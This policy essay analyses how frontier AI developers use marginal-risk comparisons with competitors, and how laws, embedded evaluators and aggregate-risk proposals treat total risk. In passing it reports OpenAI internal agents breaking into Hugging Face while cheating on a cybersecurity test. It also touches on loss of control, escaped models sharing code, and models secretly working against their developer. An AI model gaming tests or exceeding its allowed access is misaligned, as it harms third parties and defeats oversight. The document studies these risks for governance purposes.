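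Google DeepMind tightened one of its marginal-risk rules and loosened another during 2025. The February version of its framework said that adopting its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and the September version dropped this. The February version also allowed weaker security if a model resembled widely available ones that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version instead compared the model with public models that had weaker security and dropped the condition about their record, which makes a lower security level easier to justify.

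### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta put the comparison with other models into the threshold itself. A model met the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Frontier Model Forum explains that Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models.

Suppose two companies' models could each guide the same attack, and nothing else could. If either model disappeared, an attacker could use the other, so neither meets the test, even though the attack would be impossible if neither existed. In the notation used for the stream, the aggregate harm is D and each model's marginal contribution is zero.

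The order of arrival matters, as it did on the stream, but in the opposite way. The first model is critical when it arrives, but the second never is. Meta said it would stop developing a critical model whose risk it couldn't mitigate. That rule would bind only the company that built such a model first, and perhaps only until another company caught up.

Meta also had lower thresholds, "moderate" and "high", which depended on how much help a model gave, so a second model wouldn't necessarily be exempt from all safeguards. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

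They compare this kind of reasoning with a case from liability law. A miner has worked in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say that its precautions would have made no difference. Some courts hold every owner liable anyway.

Microsoft and Amazon also compared their models with what was already available. In its framework, Microsoft considered what a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including models that anyone can download. Amazon considered whether a model gives help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Neither phrase has a date, so the comparison can become easier to pass every year. Amazon's example suggests a baseline of search engines, but a competitor's chatbot is also an existing tool, so readers can't be sure which baseline the company means.

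### Anthropic's rewrite in 2026

All of this wording dates from 2025, and AI developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite.

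Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several companies, so if a careful one paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

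Anthropic describes the old policy as a promise to reach acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what others did. This overstates the commitment in version 2.2, which already had a clause about competitors. The new version makes that exception part of the policy's design. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections. GovAI's initial reaction to the update was "rather negative".

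The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that analyses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards. Anthropic must also say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is limited. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the case about misaligned models consists mostly of claims about Anthropic's own models and safeguards, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These claims don't depend on what other companies have released.

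If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it also has to:

1. compare its models and safeguards with its competitors',
2. explain how the comparison affected its judgement,
3. set out the benefits of continuing, and
4. report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve it too. Most mining companies have to do less than this before they call their contribution small.

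The definition of a marginal risk analysis is weaker. It describes an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are "relatively lower" in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The phrase "relatively lower" could mean a small addition or a small share of a large total, and the second is the ratio argument that California's judges rejected. Which risks count as unavoidable also depends on which developer is doing the assessment. Neither Anthropic nor a competitor can prevent the other's release, so each can put the other's risk in its baseline, although together they could avoid both risks.

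Some of Anthropic's thresholds still have a fixed baseline. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Fixed baselines aren't always stricter, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice the fastest extended rate observed before AI contributed significantly to the research. Suppose progress used to be ten units a year and is still ten, but would have fallen to four without help from AI. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic clarified in July that such a case would not cross the threshold, because AI's help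 and the underlying slowdown may continue to cancel out. But they may also stop cancelling out, and progress would then speed up sharply.

Version 3.4 also commits Anthropic to delaying a model that crosses this threshold for automated research in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's protection is worse. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when an argument from marginal risk is most tempting.

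Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause makes Anthropic's promise to consider pausing more credible, but that promise is still weaker than a commitment to pause.

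### What the law fixes

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The passage METR quotes leaves each company to define its thresholds for catastrophic risk. But the statute's definition of that risk contains a baseline. It excludes information from a model if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

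An AI developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a competitor's chatbot. In Chen and Alaga's terms, this is close to a pre-AI baseline, and the release of more models doesn't by itself change it. AI output might still enter the baseline indirectly. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the next company could cite it.

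The European Union's AI Act comes with a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Depending on the baseline, a competitor's release might change what a model must do to reach a tier such as "gives significant uplift", but it doesn't change what a model must do to reach a tier such as "can guide a novice through every step".

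Williams and colleagues think the Code allows companies to compare their models with open ones, which anyone can download, when deciding on security. There is little point in guarding a model against theft if an equally capable one is free. They find it less clear whether companies may make such comparisons for other safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers. Markus Anderljung, one of the five researchers, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so a company's lawyers would probably find it unclear too.

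### The case for marginal risk

Williams and colleagues criticise comparisons with competitors but consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general. Absolute risk is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. To calculate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, an AI developer would need to know how many people want to carry one out, how many would try, and how often they would succeed. An uplift trial can show that a model doubles novices' success rate, but it doesn't measure how many people want to attack or how many would try.

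A marginal comparison also measures how much a safeguard would reduce risk. Suppose an attacker's chance of success was 5% before AI, is 11% with a free model that nobody can withdraw, and would be 12% with a new model. Withholding the new model would lower the chance by one percentage point, not seven. The AI developer should know this if the safeguard is expensive or blocks useful medical research. The one-point figure assumes that attackers would find the free model and switch to it, which may not be true.

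The Frontier Model Forum has three objections to a fixed baseline. It could hold back careful companies while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Companies may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment alone raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 8%, a comparison with 2021 would wrongly attribute the three-point increase to the model.

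The first two objections are about competition, and better measurement won't answer them. The third applies only to baselines tied to a date. OpenAI's "tools available in 2021" holds everything as it was that year, while Google DeepMind's world without generative AI removes the AI but keeps the cheaper equipment. The second kind is better for measuring what AI has added. It will become harder to use as AI spreads into search engines and laboratory software, because a control group without any AI will be less and less representative of real people.

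*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, rather than where AI creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. Without AI, the chance of such an escape is zero, so the marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline equals the total risk, and only a post-AI baseline could make it look small.

Williams and colleagues note that nuclear energy and transport already use marginal risk. One European transport principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the level of danger cannot rise from one system to the next. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

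An AI developer can report against both baselines. A trial with both control groups would cost more, but it would show that the new model adds one success in a hundred over the best existing chatbot and that AI as a whole has added seven. Chen and Alaga ask AI developers at least to state which baseline they use. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptably high, which requires someone to track the total increase from AI.

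## Which of the causes apply to AI developers

Even if an AI developer reported its model's risk against both baselines, readers would learn little about the risk from all models together. A developer that tried to estimate that total would face most of the difficulties a mining company faces in estimating the total harm to a caribou herd.

Williams and colleagues compare AI developers with airlines and asbestos mines but don't discuss environmental assessment, so the comparison with mines and dams is an inference. But several of the causes also appear in writing about AI:

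| Cause of understatement | Does it apply to an AI developer? | Who makes the point about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of area and period | Yes, as a choice of which threats to study and when | Inference from reviews of the frameworks |
| Other companies' uncertain plans | Yes for unreleased models and hidden safeguards, less for released models | Williams and colleagues |
| Degraded baseline | Yes, if the baseline includes existing models | Williams and colleagues; *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* |
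| No power over others | Yes, but a few companies could agree among themselves | Anthropic, in its 2026 policy |
| Interest in approval | Yes, and the developer also makes the decision | Williams and colleagues on competition; the rest is inference |

### Which threats the developer studies

An AI developer chooses which kinds of catastrophe to look for, much as other developers choose a study area on a map. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, found that nine of them monitored between two and four kinds of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Most companies didn't explain why they chose some risks and left out others, and almost none had a process for finding new ones. A few well-chosen risks may cover most of the danger, but without an explanation, readers can't tell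 whether a company made its choice for good reasons or for convenience.

The boundary between companies is also hard to draw. Other firms retrain a model for their own purposes and connect it to their own software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that assessments can miss risks where one company's system joins another's, because standards give little guidance on who should assess the combination.

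An assessment that starts when a model is released would also miss harm from the developer's earlier internal use. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that AI developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, while most regulation applies only at release. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

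An AI developer also decides how much to put into each release. Under a limit of 10% per release, a model that raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% would fail. The developer could instead release two updates that each raised it by 9.5%, which would pass both times and have almost the same total effect. California's judges objected to this kind of subdivision at the Hanford power plant. A limit on the rise per month would prevent this for one developer. But if ten developers each raised the attacker's chance by a permitted 1% a month, it would still rise by about 10% a month.

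### Judging a competitor's model

An AI developer that wants to weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker has to know a lot about the competitor. Williams and colleagues divide the argument into three steps, each of which the developer has to establish:

1. The competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold.
2. The competitor doesn't have equivalent safeguards.
3. Weakening the developer's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

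An error at any step can undo the argument. If a developer had an independent 80% chance of being right at each of the three steps, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. The 80% is invented and may be too high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A developer will usually know even less about a competitor's model.

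The second step is difficult because companies keep some safeguards secret, for security or commercial reasons, and a model's answers don't reveal all of its safeguards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes a related case from December 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called v3.2 whose documentation didn't mention any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, or run none.

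Outsiders can test AI models, which gives AI developers one advantage over mining companies here. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can download and test it. Outsiders can also test a closed model once it is on sale. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests on each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports. Anthropic concluded that two of OpenAI's models behaved as well as its own or better, and that two others showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse.

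For these tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, so the results show more about the models than about the protection an attacker would face. The results also became outdated quickly because both companies released newer models after the tests.

Government testers can sometimes see a product earlier than a competitor could. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI later found two unknown security flaws and used them in an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI was testing one product's security under a voluntary agreement, so the result doesn't show that it could measure catastrophic risk across the industry.

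Suppose the developer gets the first two steps right. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which the total risk from misuse would then stay the same. Attackers must know about the competitor's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

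The effect of one company weakening its filter depends heavily on whether attackers switch to the weakest model. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of all attackers as users, and each company's filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests. One company then weakens its filter so that it lets through 50%. If the attackers stay where they are, 14% of all dangerous requests get through, rising to 50% if the other four companies weaken their filters to match. If every attacker moves to the weakest model, 50% get through before the other four companies change anything.

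Two models together can also be more dangerous than either alone. Suppose an attack has two stages. The first model gives an attacker a 50% chance of completing stage one and a 10% chance of completing stage two, and the second model gives the reverse. An attacker who uses only one model succeeds 5% of the time, but one who uses the better model for each stage succeeds 25% of the time. If the first model's developer removed the model's safeguards because an equally dangerous model was already available, it would expect to add no risk but would raise the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 25%.

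### A race to the bottom or a slow rise

Williams and colleagues argue that safety standards could erode even if companies judged each other's models perfectly. One way is a "race to the bottom", in which the least careful company sets the baseline and the others quickly weaken their safeguards to stay competitive. The other is a "boiling frog" effect, in which several companies each make a small cut to their safeguards that looks justified by itself, and nobody notices the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives a similar warning about shifting baselines.

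The boiling frog problem closely resembles the case of the ten projects that each cleared 7% of the remaining habitat. The race to the bottom goes further than the baseline problem at Site C, where the baseline hid the harm from BC Hydro's earlier dams but that harm wasn't a reason to build a worse one. In AI, a competitor's weak safeguards can give a developer a reason to weaken its own. Transformer warned that DeepSeek's release would strengthen this argument in the United States, because a company could ask why it shouldn't release another dangerous model if such models will exist anyway.

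Williams and colleagues argue from incentives rather than from cases in which companies had already cut their safeguards for this reason. Both paths are therefore plausible predictions, not a measured trend.

A degraded baseline is sometimes easier to repair in AI. A cleared forest takes decades to grow back, but a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. It can't do this once it has published the weights. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate despite its withdrawal. An AI developer therefore has better grounds for treating a downloadable model as permanent than for treating a competitor's hosted model that way.

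### When risks add up

An AI developer can't stop a competitor's release, just as a mining company can't close a neighbour's logging road. How much an AI developer can achieve by restraining itself depends on the kind of risk.

An attacker may need only one model, so the risk of misuse may depend on whichever model has the weakest safeguards. If attackers can find that model and switch to it, a company that is already careful may do little to reduce the risk by becoming more careful.

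Accidental harms, by contrast, add up across models. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with its number of users, and a second such model with its own users adds to the total. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two could double it. With ten such models acting independently, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The tenth model adds about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

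But the models may not be independent. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how models with similar training data or designs can fail together. If all ten models share a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one failure stays at 1%, but all ten may fail at once. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which could do more harm than separate failures.

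The number of companies also matters. Northeastern British Columbia has thousands of gas wells, while perhaps three to ten companies develop frontier AI. Some critics of marginal risk conclude that no frontier developer can call its own risk small. Each company accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the total risk. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

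Others reply that a developer's marginal contribution to the risk can be much smaller than an equal share. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens, and there is only a 10% chance that it has made its AI safe. The chance of catastrophe would be 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points.

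This arithmetic is correct, but any of the three developers can use it. The table compares that example with two others, in which any one failure is enough for a catastrophe:

| Three developers | Total risk | Each developer's marginal contribution | The three contributions added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk each, independent | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
| 1% risk from a flaw they all share | 1% | 0 | 0 |
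| 80% chance each of building a deadly AI | 89.3% | 2.9 points | 8.6 points |

In the last row, all three developers can truthfully report a contribution of 2.9 points, and these contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total. The earlier result about adding up contributions doesn't apply, because each developer now treats the other two as already there.

The critics accepted that their estimate works better when the risks are small. It also requires the risks to be independent, which is doubtful for companies that use similar technology. On the other hand, a third developer may make the other two hurry. An estimate of the third developer's marginal contribution omits this effect, just as an estimate of a mine's contribution omits the later projects that use its road.

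The small number of developers helps more with reaching an agreement. In the example with the 80% chances, a developer who stops alone prevents 2.9 points of risk, but three who stop together prevent all 89.3. A government could also act on all of them at once. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory tests by outside experts and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. A single developer has no such power over other companies' models.

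Courts may also reject a small marginal contribution as an excuse, as some do in cases like the asbestos miner's. Williams and colleagues think an AI developer would be especially exposed if it recognised a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor. The developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. They don't offer a full legal analysis, though.

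### The pressure to release

An AI developer that decides for itself whether to release a model may lose customers to a competitor if it waits. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overrate its own safeguards or underrate its competitors', and that competition can make both errors worse.

They also mention incentives in the other direction. A company with a good safety record may attract customers and skilled staff, comply more easily with future laws and suffer less damage to its reputation after an incident. These benefits give AI developers some reason to be careful about their own models, but much less reason to pay for a study of all developers' models together.

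In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are one side's claims, and they concern how OpenAI handled its own models rather than its comparisons with competitors.

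### The outside evaluators of 2026

AI companies made two sets of promises in September 2026 to let outsiders check their work. In one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their own models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of it as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

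Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Under the independent-assessor test from the mining example, whether these evaluators would reduce the bias in a company's reports about itself is a separate question from whether anyone would then assess the total harm.

Whether bias applies depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty resembles the ordinary audits in Gujarat, where each plant chose and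 paid its auditor. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money, which would remove one of these problems, payment by the developer.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it will study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects which staff it can speak to |
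| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi considers the investigations worthwhile and the organisations credible, but says they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. Mother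 Jones has its own interest in the matter because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the complaint.

Evaluators also need to be able to publish findings that reflect badly on a developer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

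Some evaluators may have less freedom. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

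Even a free and honest evaluator has limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

These evaluators will probably reduce bias somewhat. They could find that a filter said to stop 99% of dangerous requests stops only 90%. But all four of OpenAI's agreements concern OpenAI's models, and the accord asks each company's auditor to check that company's controls. Six excellent audits could still leave nobody responsible for assessing total harm, as with the forty caribou reports.

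METR is better placed than most to compare companies, because it helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and was looking into incidents at Anthropic. But Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Protecting trade secrets this way is a reasonable aim, but it would make it harder for the people who know most about one company's models to compare them with a competitor's.

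### Proposals to assess the total

Risks can be added up only if companies report them in a common unit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve companies published scores for the probability or severity of the risks they had modelled. The same obstacle arose in the Alberta oil sands, where developers used incompatible definitions of habitat.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) outlines a way to get such figures. AI developers would describe the possible paths to a catastrophe and estimate the probability and severity of each. Independent experts would check the work, and a regulator would compare the results with limits set in advance. But a limit for each model wouldn't limit the total risk, so the regulator would also need a limit for all the models together. If each model were allowed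 a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, twenty models at that limit, with independent risks, would bring the total to about 2%.

Insurers have a financial reason to consider total losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes "accumulation risk", the danger that one event causes losses under many policies at once. A method that defeats the safeguards of many models could do this, as could a flaw in software that most AI agents use. An insurer that covers hundreds of companies could go bankrupt if it treated their losses as unrelated. But an insurer would count only the losses it had agreed to cover, and a catastrophe could cause far more harm than that.

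Mehta's proposal comes closest to creating a public body that assesses total harm. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, which address both the safety of each bank and risks that build up across many banks. AI companies and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a public coordinator. The coordinator would look for patterns across companies and could call for stronger safeguards when capabilities rose quickly. The plan would initially cover only models that companies use internally.

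For each model, Mehta would multiply the computing power used to train it by a score for its autonomy and a score for its reach, both between zero and one. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach score of 0.5 would get 40. Another with 200 units and scores of 0.5 and 0.1 would get 10. The coordinator could add these to get 50. The result estimates how much damage the models could do if they went wrong, not how likely they are to go wrong.

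But the scores bring back a moving baseline. Mehta measures autonomy against the most autonomous system seen so far, and reach against the most widely used model. If every model came to affect twice as many people, the reach scores and the total of 50 would stay the same. Mehta considers this adjustment appropriate because it keeps the scores relative to the industry's frontier, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of total risk. Mehta would also track whether models cross fixed danger thresholds and how fast they improve on standard tasks, which could reveal some of what the scores miss.

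The plan also accounts for how much access outside testers have. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours of testing by a fully independent expert count as 100 if the expert can examine the model's internals, but only 20 if the expert can only use the model as an ordinary customer would. A company that restricted its evaluators' access would therefore get less credit for their work and would need stronger safeguards.

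Mehta suggests that CAISI handle the technical work in the United States and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, receive the reports. Neither agency can require the reports, so Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.
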